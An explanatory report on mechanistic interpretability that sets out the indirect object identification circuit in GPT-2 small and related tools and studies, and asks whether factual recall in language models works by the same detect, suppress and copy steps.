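# Does factual recall in language models work like the indirect object circuit: detect, suppress, copy?

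## The question, the two tasks and the tools

Factual recall means completing a prompt with a fact that the prompt does not contain. A language model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has to draw the answer from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how it does this by reverse-engineering trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. They often look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components that together carry out one behaviour.

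In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described one of the most detailed circuits on record, for a task other than factual recall. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They traced this task, which they called indirect object identification (IOI), to a set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that detect the repeated name, reduce attention to it and copy the remaining name to the output.

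### Two prompts and one claim

| | IOI | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | The capital of France is |
| Right answer | Mary | Paris |
| Place of the answer in the prompt | second word | none |
| Wrong answers in the prompt | John, twice | none |

A fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an answer (Paris). Papers on IOI also use "subject", but for the person who does the giving, so this report says "the repeated name" instead.

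A model might recall a fact by the same steps as the IOI circuit. Some components would detect a feature of the prompt that distinguishes the wrong candidates, where a candidate is any token the model might output next. Others would suppress attention to those wrong candidates, and a last group would copy the remaining candidate to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Few researchers have explicitly defended this claim, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. The table gives a reason to doubt it. Every step of the IOI algorithm works on names in the prompt, and the hard part is choosing between them. The France prompt has no repeated word to detect and no rival capital to suppress attention to. It does not contain "Paris" either, so a mechanism that only copied words from the prompt could not produce the answer.

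That is a reason for doubt, not yet a refutation. Attention works on vectors, and the vector at the word "France" may come to hold much more than the word itself. If it already holds something about Paris when a late attention head reads it, the head could still copy the answer from information that the model itself added.

### What happens inside a transformer

GPT-2 and the models that followed it are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and compare it to a communication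 channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. Leaving out normalisation, a rescaling step, the update at layer ℓ and position i is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here x is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its MLP, or feed-forward part. Each layer only adds to the stream, so a later component can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. This matters for any claim about suppression.

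An attention head moves information from earlier positions to a later one. At position i it computes a query vector, and at every position j up to i a key vector. The dot products of query and keys go through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. To say that a head "attends to" Mary is to say that the weight on Mary's position is large. The head then multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix and writes the weighted sum:

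$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights A determine where the head reads, and the matrix W_OV determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, and much of the argument over recall depends on this distinction. A head may stop copying "John" because its weight on John's positions has shrunk, even though W_OV is unchanged. Since the weights sum to 1, the weight John's positions lose goes to other positions. Another head may attend strongly to "John" but lower the score of "John" because its W_OV writes with the opposite sign. W_OV also doesn't have to copy. In principle, it could turn a vector that represents France into one that represents Paris, in which case the head itself would store part of the fact.

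Attention heads read only from their own position and earlier ones. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" can therefore include information from "capital of". In "France has its capital in", the relation comes after "France", so the model has to combine subject and relation at a later position.

The MLP transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of the MLP as a memory of keys and values. Each hidden unit, or neuron, responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and the more strongly it responds, the more of its fixed output vector it adds to the stream. MLPs are therefore an obvious place to look for stored facts, but the IOI study concentrated on attention heads and did not intervene on MLPs.

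The model makes its prediction from the final vector at the last token of the prompt. It multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, up to the normalisation, so a researcher can calculate the direct contribution of each head and each MLP.

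The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the score of the right token minus the score of a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference, so a difference of 2 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both names' scores equally, such as a component that only predicts that some name comes next, leaves the difference unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives, but they warn that it can rise either because the right token's score went up or because the wrong token's score went down, and they advise checking the two scores separately. A claim about suppression needs that check, as well as a sensible wrong token. The IOI sentence contains one,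 but for the France prompt the experimenter has to pick, and "Rome", "Lyon" and "London" may give different results.

### Tools that intervene

Ablation, the oldest of these tools, removes a component's output and measures how the prediction changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a kind of constant. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it produces internal states that never occur in ordinary use. Mean ablation replaces the output with an average over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar of the sentence but removed the information about which name repeats.

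A drop after ablation shows that the model was relying on the component for something. If there is no drop, the model may still have been relying on it, because other components may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which this backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so only about 30 percent of the effect was visible.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value with the value from a run on another prompt. The experimenter might run the model on "The capital of France is", save the output of one MLP, run it again on "The capital of Italy is" with that saved output in place, and see whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the effect on a scale:

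$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Zero means the patch had no effect, and one means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The same paper recommends measuring logit difference rather than probability, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

A patch can go in either direction. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to bring the answer back. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the model needs that component. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show why the results can differ. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting A alone does damage, but restoring A alone achieves nothing while B stays corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring one helps,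 but corrupting one does nothing because the other still works.

Patching detects only components whose effects differ between the two prompts. If one prompt is about France and the other about Italy, patching misses a component that signals that the answer is a city, because it contributes equally to both runs. The choice of prompts matters just as much for IOI. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps a repetition but reverses the right answer, so patching picks out components that track which name repeats. If the second "John" becomes "Alice" instead, nothing repeats, and patching can also detect components that respond to repetition in general. An experimenter looking for a detection step has to know which of these two comparisons the prompts make.

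An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. Path patching confines the effect to chosen paths, such as from one head to the queries of a later head. Wang and colleagues introduced it in the IOI study because knowing that a head matters does not show whether it affects the output directly or through another head. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) generalised it to any set of paths. In their version, the experimenter hypothesises which paths matter and feeds every other path a different input. The hypothesis scores well if the output hardly changes. They caution that this locates the parts that matter for a behaviour on one set of prompts, but does not show what those parts compute or whether the result holds for other prompts.

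These measurements require a separate run of the model for each substitution. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the same effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is only a linear approximation.

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, designed for facts. It takes three runs:

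1. In the clean run the model reads the prompt as it is, and the experimenter saves every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of ordinary token vectors. The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the last run the noise stays, but the experimenter restores one state, at one layer and position, to its clean value.

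The measure is the indirect effect, the probability of the right answer with the state restored minus its probability without:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noised, one state restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Paris})$$

A large value means that the restored state holds enough information about the subject to bring the answer back. It does not show that the model computed anything at that point, since a state late in the stack already contains the results of all the clean layers before it. Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer tends to have little effect, so experimenters usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still follows this practice, for models that fill in masked tokens. Restoring several layers makes the effect easier to see but harder to locate in the stack.

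The noise is a more serious worry. Zhang and Nanda suspect that it puts the model into states that never occur on real text, and they offer tentative evidence for this from the IOI task. On facts, they compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum"), and the peak effect of restoring MLPs in GPT-2 XL was two to five times larger with noise. They don't call the noise results illusory, but a sharp peak in a causal trace is weaker evidence than it looks until someone has repeated it with ordinary prompts.

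*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. The experimenter sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head across a window of layers, so the attention weight becomes exactly zero. If the probability of "Paris" falls sharply when the last position can no longer read from "France" at certain layers, then information needed for the prediction was passing between them there. Geva and colleagues contrast knockout, which tests where critical information travels, with causal tracing, which tests where it is located. Knockout doesn't show what the information was. It also makes each head read more from the other positions, because the remaining weights still sum to 1, and information can still travel indirectly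 through a token in between. Blocking attention this way also doesn't test whether the model suppresses attention by itself.

### Tools that only read

Other tools inspect the run without changing it. The simplest is to look at the attention weights, which show where a head reads but not what information it takes from there or whether the output depends on it. Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of a component's output at the last position and the unembedding vector of "Paris", which gives the component's direct contribution to that logit. It misses the component's effects through later components, so a head that only changes where another head attends can score close to zero even when the answer depends on it.

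The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer, applies the unembedding matrix as though the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Researchers apply it at the last position to see when "Paris" starts to score higher than the other candidates, and at the position of "France" to see what information about the subject is present there. The method assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same way as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this fails for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, where the lens gives no plausible predictions, and that the representation of features can change from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned transformation at each layer.

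Ferrando and colleagues point out that when a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, is highly accurate, this shows that the vectors contain the information but is not evidence that the model uses it. The same caution applies to the lens, even when its translation is good. If "Paris" appears among the top tokens at the position of "France", a later head could copy it, but only an intervention on that vector, or on the head that reads it, can show that the answer depends on it.

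## How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

GPT-2 small is good at the IOI task. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 sentences they generated from 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. The right name scored higher than the repeated name in 99.3 percent of them, and the mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name's average probability was only 49 percent, though, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The circuit explains how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not why it predicts a name there at all.

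"Interpretability in the Wild" describes GPT-2 small's method in three steps: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the name that is left. The paper attributes these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the table, 7.3 means head 3 of layer 7, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Position where they act | What they do | Circuit's logit difference without them |
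|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | copy information about the first "John" one position forward | 1.31 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to "went" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | turn the movers' attention away from "John" | 0.24 |
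| Mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | copy "Mary" | 2.11 |
| Negative heads | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | lower the score of "Mary" | 4.07 |
| Backup mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | mostly take over if the movers fail | not measured as a group |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, then did the same to one group of heads inside it. With every group intact, the circuit's logit difference is 3.10.

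### Detecting the repetition

In the first step, heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first and appear to record the first one's position. Head 0.10 does something similar, but spreads its attention more widely.

The model also has a second, two-stage route to the same information. The previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went" because that position now carries information about an earlier "John". Induction heads normally continue repeated patterns by raising the score of B after a sequence like A B … A, which in this sentence would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". The IOI circuit instead uses their attention as a pointer to the first "John" and a sign that the name has occurred before.

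To check these roles outside the IOI task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern, and heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most strongly to the previous token. These heads respond to repetition in general, not just to repeated names. Head 0.10 did not stand out in this test, but in ordinary web text it attends to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name.

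The detecting heads mainly pass on where the repeated name appears. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with the names in a different order reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as tampering with the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places had less than 8 percent of that effect.

Detection is the least thoroughly verified of the three steps. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that there was not enough time to test whether the duplicate token heads work by matching token embeddings or by copying information from positional embeddings. It also did not investigate how the induction heads produce a pointer.

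### Suppressing attention to "John"

The model predicts the next word at "to", so the information about the repetition has to reach that position. The S-inhibition heads carry it there. From "to", they put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". They write the result into the residual stream, and the mover heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to form their queries.

How much a mover head attends to "Mary" or the first "John" depends on how well its query matches the keys at those two positions. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the later repetition of "John" can affect the query at "to" but neither of those keys. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with path patching. They replaced only the four S-inhibition heads' contribution to the movers' queries, using values from a sentence with three unrelated names. The movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John",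 and the logit difference fell.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so that the movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal identifies the place of the first "John", so that the movers avoid that place whatever name is there. To separate the two, the experimenters took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original one. Putting random names in the same places preserves the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John" preserves the token signal but reverses the position signal. The six combinations gave these logit differences:

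| Token signal | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7 percent of the baseline:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Each s is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the token signal can also be 0. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. It probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding words at the start of the sentence barely changed the result (3.56 before and 3.57 after). With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" nearly as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

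This suppression acts on attention, before the name is copied. The S-inhibition signals change a mover's attention weights A but not its matrix W_OV. The movers then write little of "John" into the stream, so no later component has to subtract it. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues searched for heads with a large direct effect on the logits, they found the movers and the negative heads but no S-inhibition heads. Yet removing the four S-inhibition heads reduces the circuit's logit difference from 3.10 to 0.24, the largest fall in the table, because they control other heads.

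### Copying "Mary"

On average, the three mover heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more a mover attends to either name, the more strongly it writes in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

The copy score tests W_OV directly. The experimenters took the vector at a name's position just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's W_OV as though the head attended only there, and converted the result into token scores. They counted how often the name was among the top five tokens. All three movers scored above 95 percent, while an average head scored below 20 percent.

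The movers can copy a name whether or not it is the right answer. Reversing both S-inhibition signals made them attend to the first "John" and copy that instead. The copy score is computed from a vector that has passed through only one layer and represents little beyond the name itself. This is a limitation for factual recall, because the score does not measure what the same head would write if it read a vector to which later layers had added other information.

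### What the 26 heads leave unexplained

The circuit's logit difference of 3.10 is 87 percent of the full model's. In a separate measurement, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the model, or 79 percent. These logit differences are averages over many sentences, and a circuit can match the model's average without matching the model on each sentence.

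Variengien, who co-wrote the original study, got a much lower figure with a harder test called causal scrubbing, which also replaces information inside the circuit that an explanation treats as irrelevant. He kept only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads but allowed many paths into its early stages. This recovered 22 percent of the logit difference, with a spread of plus or minus 64 percentage points. His best guess was that the circuit is still one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and are hard to describe briefly.

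The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names much as the movers do but write with the opposite sign. With that sign flipped, their copy score is 98 percent. In the ordinary IOI sentence they attend mostly to "Mary", so they make the right answer less likely, and the circuit does better without them. They are a form of output suppression, which later sections discuss in general, but they don't remove "John". Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

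When the experimenters removed all three movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads compensated, so the small drop does not mean that copying was unimportant. Backup heads contributed more, the negative heads became less negative, and one of the negative heads, 10.7, began to help. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like movers, two read and copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The authors guess that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

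Backup also makes it hard to say when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues required the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness for that set is

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

The circuit's incompleteness was small when random sets or whole groups of heads were removed. A search for the worst case found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, about 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. One such set combined two mover heads, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because these sets mixed heads from different groups, they revealed little about what the circuit was missing.

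The average score alone would not have revealed these problems. A simpler circuit with no negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit falls 0.46 short. The simpler circuit scored better partly because it leaves out components that oppose the answer, but removing components at random showed that it was less complete than the 26-head circuit.

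The MLPs are a larger gap for any comparison with factual recall. The researchers left all of them running while testing the circuit. When they removed only the first MLP, the model gave "John" the higher logit. Removing any other single MLP did little, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The model needs its later MLPs for IOI, but the researchers did not determine what those MLPs do. In factual recall, where the answer may come from the MLPs, leaving them unexplained would omit much more of the mechanism.

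The head labels also do not transfer to other models. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium found a few heads with large direct effects on the output, as in GPT-2 small, but some of them did not attend to either name. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) compared circuits during the training of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved training checkpoints, and found that the algorithm often stays stable while the heads that carry it out change. Researchers looking for an analogue in factual recall should therefore identify heads by function, since head 9.9 in another model may do something unrelated.

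### Sentences in which both names repeat

If the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and the gift, both names occur twice, and a model that removed every repeated name would have no name left to choose. Wang and colleagues built prompts like this to exploit the circuit's dependence on repetition. As a control, they used a similar middle sentence with "John" in place of "Mary". Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later used different templates to test both the full model and the isolated circuit on sentences in which the correct name occurs two or three times.

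| Sentences | Study | Model's logit difference | Right name preferred | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | Wang and colleagues | 3.56 | 99.3% | 3.10 |
| Extra "John" | Wang and colleagues | 3.64 | 99.6% | – |
| "Mary" twice | Wang and colleagues | 1.23 | 76.6% | – |
| "Mary" twice | Nainani and colleagues | 2.12 | about 89% | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | Nainani and colleagues | 1.23 | – | 3.17 |

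The two studies report different error rates for sentences with "Mary" twice, 23 percent in one and about 11 percent in the other, most likely because they used different templates. The two values of 1.23 are a coincidence, since one is for sentences with "Mary" twice and the other is for sentences with "Mary" three times. Both studies found that repeating the right name weakens the model's preference for it, but that the model usually still prefers it.

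The drop supports a role for repetition. An extra "John" slightly helped the model, so the longer text alone did not cause the damage. But the three-step description predicts a tie when both names repeat, and the model still does far better than chance, so something must determine which repetition it acts on. The position and token signals could do this, because they direct the movers away from one particular name and place rather than from anything repeated. In these sentences the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which would explain why the preference weakens. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model weighs the two.

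The isolated circuit does better than the full model on these sentences, which is a reason for caution about the method. Nainani and colleagues call the cause S2 Hacking, after S2, the usual label for the second occurrence of the repeated giver (here "John"). They trace it to the way the experiment removes everything outside the circuit. The circuit includes the detecting heads only at S2. At the second "Mary", the experiment replaces their outputs with averages, which removes the information that "Mary" repeats. The S-inhibition heads then receive a clear signal about "John" and little competing signal about "Mary", unlike in the full model.

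Nainani and colleagues also found that the model reuses all 26 heads on the altered sentences. These heads are more general than the three-step summary suggests, and the isolated circuit's success does not show that the full model applies the same rule.

### The order in which the parts develop

Detection, suppression and copying work together in a trained model, but earlier stages of training show what happens when one of them is missing. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training. They measured how often the right name outscored the repeated one, so guessing would give 50 percent. All three models started near chance, got worse and then recovered almost completely. Their lowest scores were 31.7, 29.3 and 36.3 percent, reached at step 2,000 of 143,000 for the two smaller models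 and step 1,000 for the largest.

The dip also appeared in nine further runs of the 160M model with different random seeds, data orders or starting parameters, and its low point averaged 27.7 percent. During the dip, the model kept getting better at predicting text in general. The result concerns only the model's preference between two names. At its low point, the 160M model's most likely next word was neither name on 98.7 percent of prompts.

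*Detection Without Suppression*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, reports the same kind of dip in 15 training runs from two model families. It tested for detection with linear probes on the vector at the second "John". During the dip in Pythia-160M, a probe identified whether the name was a repetition with 99 percent accuracy, while the model chose the right name only 41 percent of the time.

The probe's 99 percent result is only about ten points above the roughly 89 percent it reached on an untrained network with random parameters. Attention in an untrained network still mixes earlier tokens into later positions, which probably leaves enough trace of the repetition for a classifier to detect. The probe also doesn't show whether later heads use the information.

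Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the model uses the state at the second "John" by replacing it with the vector from a sentence that had "Alice" there. At the 160M model's low point during training, this improved the logit difference by 0.95, from −0.75 to 0.20. In the fully trained model, the same replacement reduced it by 4.12, from 3.79 to −0.33. The original state therefore hurts the choice at the low point but is essential to it by the end of training. Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects, 0.92 and −4.13, so the experiment shows that the state matters but doesn't isolate repetition as the cause.

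*Detection Without Suppression* reports changes of 0.94 and −4.13 for a similar replacement. These figures are close enough to Dahiya and Blondin's that the two papers may report overlapping experiments, so counting them as independent confirmations would be unwise.

The evidence for early copying is stronger. Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model whose output seemed to hurt the answer, then tested them on new names and templates. Replacing each head's output with its average on sentences without repetition improved the logit difference by 0.80 at the low point. The same procedure improved it by 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

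This alone does not show that the heads copy a name, so the experimenters replaced only what the heads read at the first "John" with information from a sentence that had another name there. In the 160M model, the score of "John" fell by 2.03 and the score of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The heads were copying whichever name they read there, well before the model could do the task.

To trace suppression, they chose the head in each finished model whose removal most weakened the preference for the correct name, and followed it back through training. In the 160M model this was head 8.9. In the finished model, it puts 93 percent of its attention on the second "John" and strongly lowers that name's score. At the low point in accuracy, it put less than 1 percent of its attention there and had almost no direct effect on the score of "John". A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, its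 attention to the second "John" was 85 percent.

They then transplanted the head's mature parameters into the model at its low point and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, closing 35 percent of the gap to the trained model. Equivalent transplants closed 68 percent of the gap in the 410M model and 41 percent in the 1B model. One head was enough to reverse the early preference on many prompts, but it doesn't account for the whole recovery. The finished 160M model still chose the right name 78 percent of the time when the experimenters disabled head 8.9.

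Copying can therefore develop before suppression, and without suppression it can make the answer worse. A model can also contain information about a repetition before it uses that information to choose correctly. Finding detection, suppression or copying in a model is poor evidence for the other two. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once the model has a mechanism that promotes the repeated name, or the order may depend on the training data.

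This suppression also differs from the kind in GPT-2 small. Head 8.9 reads the second "John" from the last position, as an S-inhibition head does, but Dahiya and Blondin show that it suppresses the output, lowering the score of "John" directly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists heads 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9 as the S-inhibition heads of Pythia-160M and puts heads that lower the wrong name's score at the output in a separate group, so the finished Pythia model seems to have both kinds. *Detection Without Suppression* reports that S-inhibition heads had no large measurable effect during the dip and later contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the movers, but ablation results like these do not separate an effect on attention from a direct effect on the score. The training studies support the view that suppression in general develops late, but the best-documented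 example is a head that works differently from 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in GPT-2 small.

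## What would make factual recall analogous to this circuit

In the IOI circuit, "Mary" wins because earlier heads have turned the movers' attention away from "John". A model that recalled "Paris" by the same steps would have to meet four conditions:

1. An early component signals which candidate is wrong.
2. That signal lowers a later head's attention to the wrong candidate.
3. A late attention head copies the candidate that is left.
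4. The steps happen in this order, and each depends on the one before.

A model can meet some of these conditions without the others, so each needs its own experiment. If a late head copies "Paris" from the position of "France" but nothing has suppressed its attention to another city, recall has little in common with the IOI circuit beyond the final copying step.

### Testing each step

To look for detection, an experimenter needs two prompts with the same candidates but different wrong answers. In IOI, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "Mary" the wrong name. For facts, "The capital of Australia is" and "The largest city in Australia is" come close. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are plausible after both prompts, but each is correct for only one. The experimenter can patch the outputs of early components from one prompt into the other and record the score of each city.

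If a component signals in the capital prompt that "Sydney" is wrong, moving its output into the other prompt should lower "Sydney". A component that signals that "Canberra" is right could change the logit difference by the same amount, but a third candidate such as "Melbourne" can help distinguish the two. A signal against "Sydney" should raise "Canberra" and "Melbourne" about equally relative to "Sydney", while a signal for "Canberra" should raise it relative to both. The detection condition fails if the early components that affect the answer carry information about the subject, the relation or the right answer but not about which candidate is wrong. Finding information about the wrong candidate with a probe would not be enough to meet the condition.

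To test the effect on attention, the experimenter can use path patching, as Wang and colleagues did for the S-inhibition heads, so that the altered signal reaches only the late head's queries. The condition holds if the head then attends more to the wrong candidate and the model favors the right answer less. It fails if the attention weights barely change, or if they change but the prediction stays the same.

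Facts raise a difficulty here that IOI does not. "Mary" and "John" are at different positions, so a head can attend to one and not the other. But "Canberra" and "Sydney" do not appear in the prompt, and if the model retrieves both of them into the vector at "Australia", a single attention weight multiplies both. Leaving out normalisation, the head's contribution to the logit difference is

$$\text{contribution} = A\,(c_{\text{Canberra}} - c_{\text{Sydney}})$$

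Here A is the head's attention to "Australia", and each c is the amount the head would add to that city's logit if it attended only to "Australia". Lowering A makes the gap smaller but cannot change which city is ahead. Attention suppression could choose between the two cities only if they were at different positions or if different heads extracted them. With different heads, the model could reduce attention to "Australia" in the head that extracts "Sydney" without changing the other head. To show that the attention condition holds, an experimenter would first have to find one of these arrangements.

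To test whether a head copies, an experimenter can change what it reads while keeping its attention weights fixed. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a study of how irrelevant sentences before a prompt make models less accurate. They replaced the value that a head read at one position. The selected heads' output moved towards the replacement token and away from the original, more strongly than in control heads. Because the attention weights were fixed, the change had to come from what the heads wrote. In a test of recall, the experimenter could replace the vector at "Australia" with one from "Canada", and the output of a head that copies should move from "Canberra" to "Ottawa".

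That result would not settle whether the head copies the answer or produces it, so the experimenter also has to check whether "Canberra" was already present in the vector. If the head writes "Canberra" after reading an early vector that represents little more than the word "Australia", the head stores the fact. The copying condition also fails if "Canberra" first appears in the output of an MLP at the last position.

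Layer order is only weak evidence for the order of the steps, because an early component can affect the output by a route that skips the later ones. A better test is to corrupt the detecting component and then restore only the late head's normal attention. If this brings back the right answer, detection was working through that attention; if not, most of the effect took another route. The order would also differ from the indirect object circuit's if a head wrote "Sydney" at the last position and a later component then removed it.

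### Two kinds of suppression

The IOI circuit relies on attention suppression, which stops a head from writing a candidate. Output suppression removes the candidate after a head has written it. Both can produce exactly the same preference between two answers, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a mover head has equal attention scores for a right and a wrong candidate, so that it gives each a weight of 0.5. It adds 4 times its attention weight to each candidate's logit, which gives both a logit of 2. Now suppose an earlier head lowers the attention score of the wrong candidate by 2. Softmax turns the scores into these weights:

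$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88 \qquad \frac{e^{-2}}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.12$$

The logits become 3.52 and 0.48, a difference of about 3.05. In another model the attention stays equal, and a later component subtracts 3.05 from the wrong candidate's logit.

| Invented model | Attention to right and wrong | Right logit | Wrong logit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
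| Attention suppression | 0.88 and 0.12 | 3.52 | 0.48 | 3.05 |
| Output suppression | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.05 | 3.05 |

If these were the only two tokens in the vocabulary, both suppressing models would give the right answer a probability of about 95 percent. The separate logits differ in this example, but they don't reliably distinguish the two models, because a later component could add 1.52 to one logit, subtract 1.52 from the other, and exactly match the effect of attention suppression.

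Patching the attention weights distinguishes attention suppression from output suppression. The experimenter runs the model with suppression active but resets the mover's attention weights to 0.5 and 0.5, their values in a run without suppression. The logit difference falls from 3.05 to 0 in the model with attention suppression. It stays at 3.05 in the model with output suppression, because the mover's attention did not produce it. Path patching can also check this by sending the suppressing component's output only to the mover's queries or only to the logits.

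In real models, a later component may respond to what the mover writes, so resetting the mover's attention also changes that component's output. The experimenter can hold this output fixed in a second run to see how much of the effect depends on it. A single head can also both change another head's attention and directly lower a token's logit.

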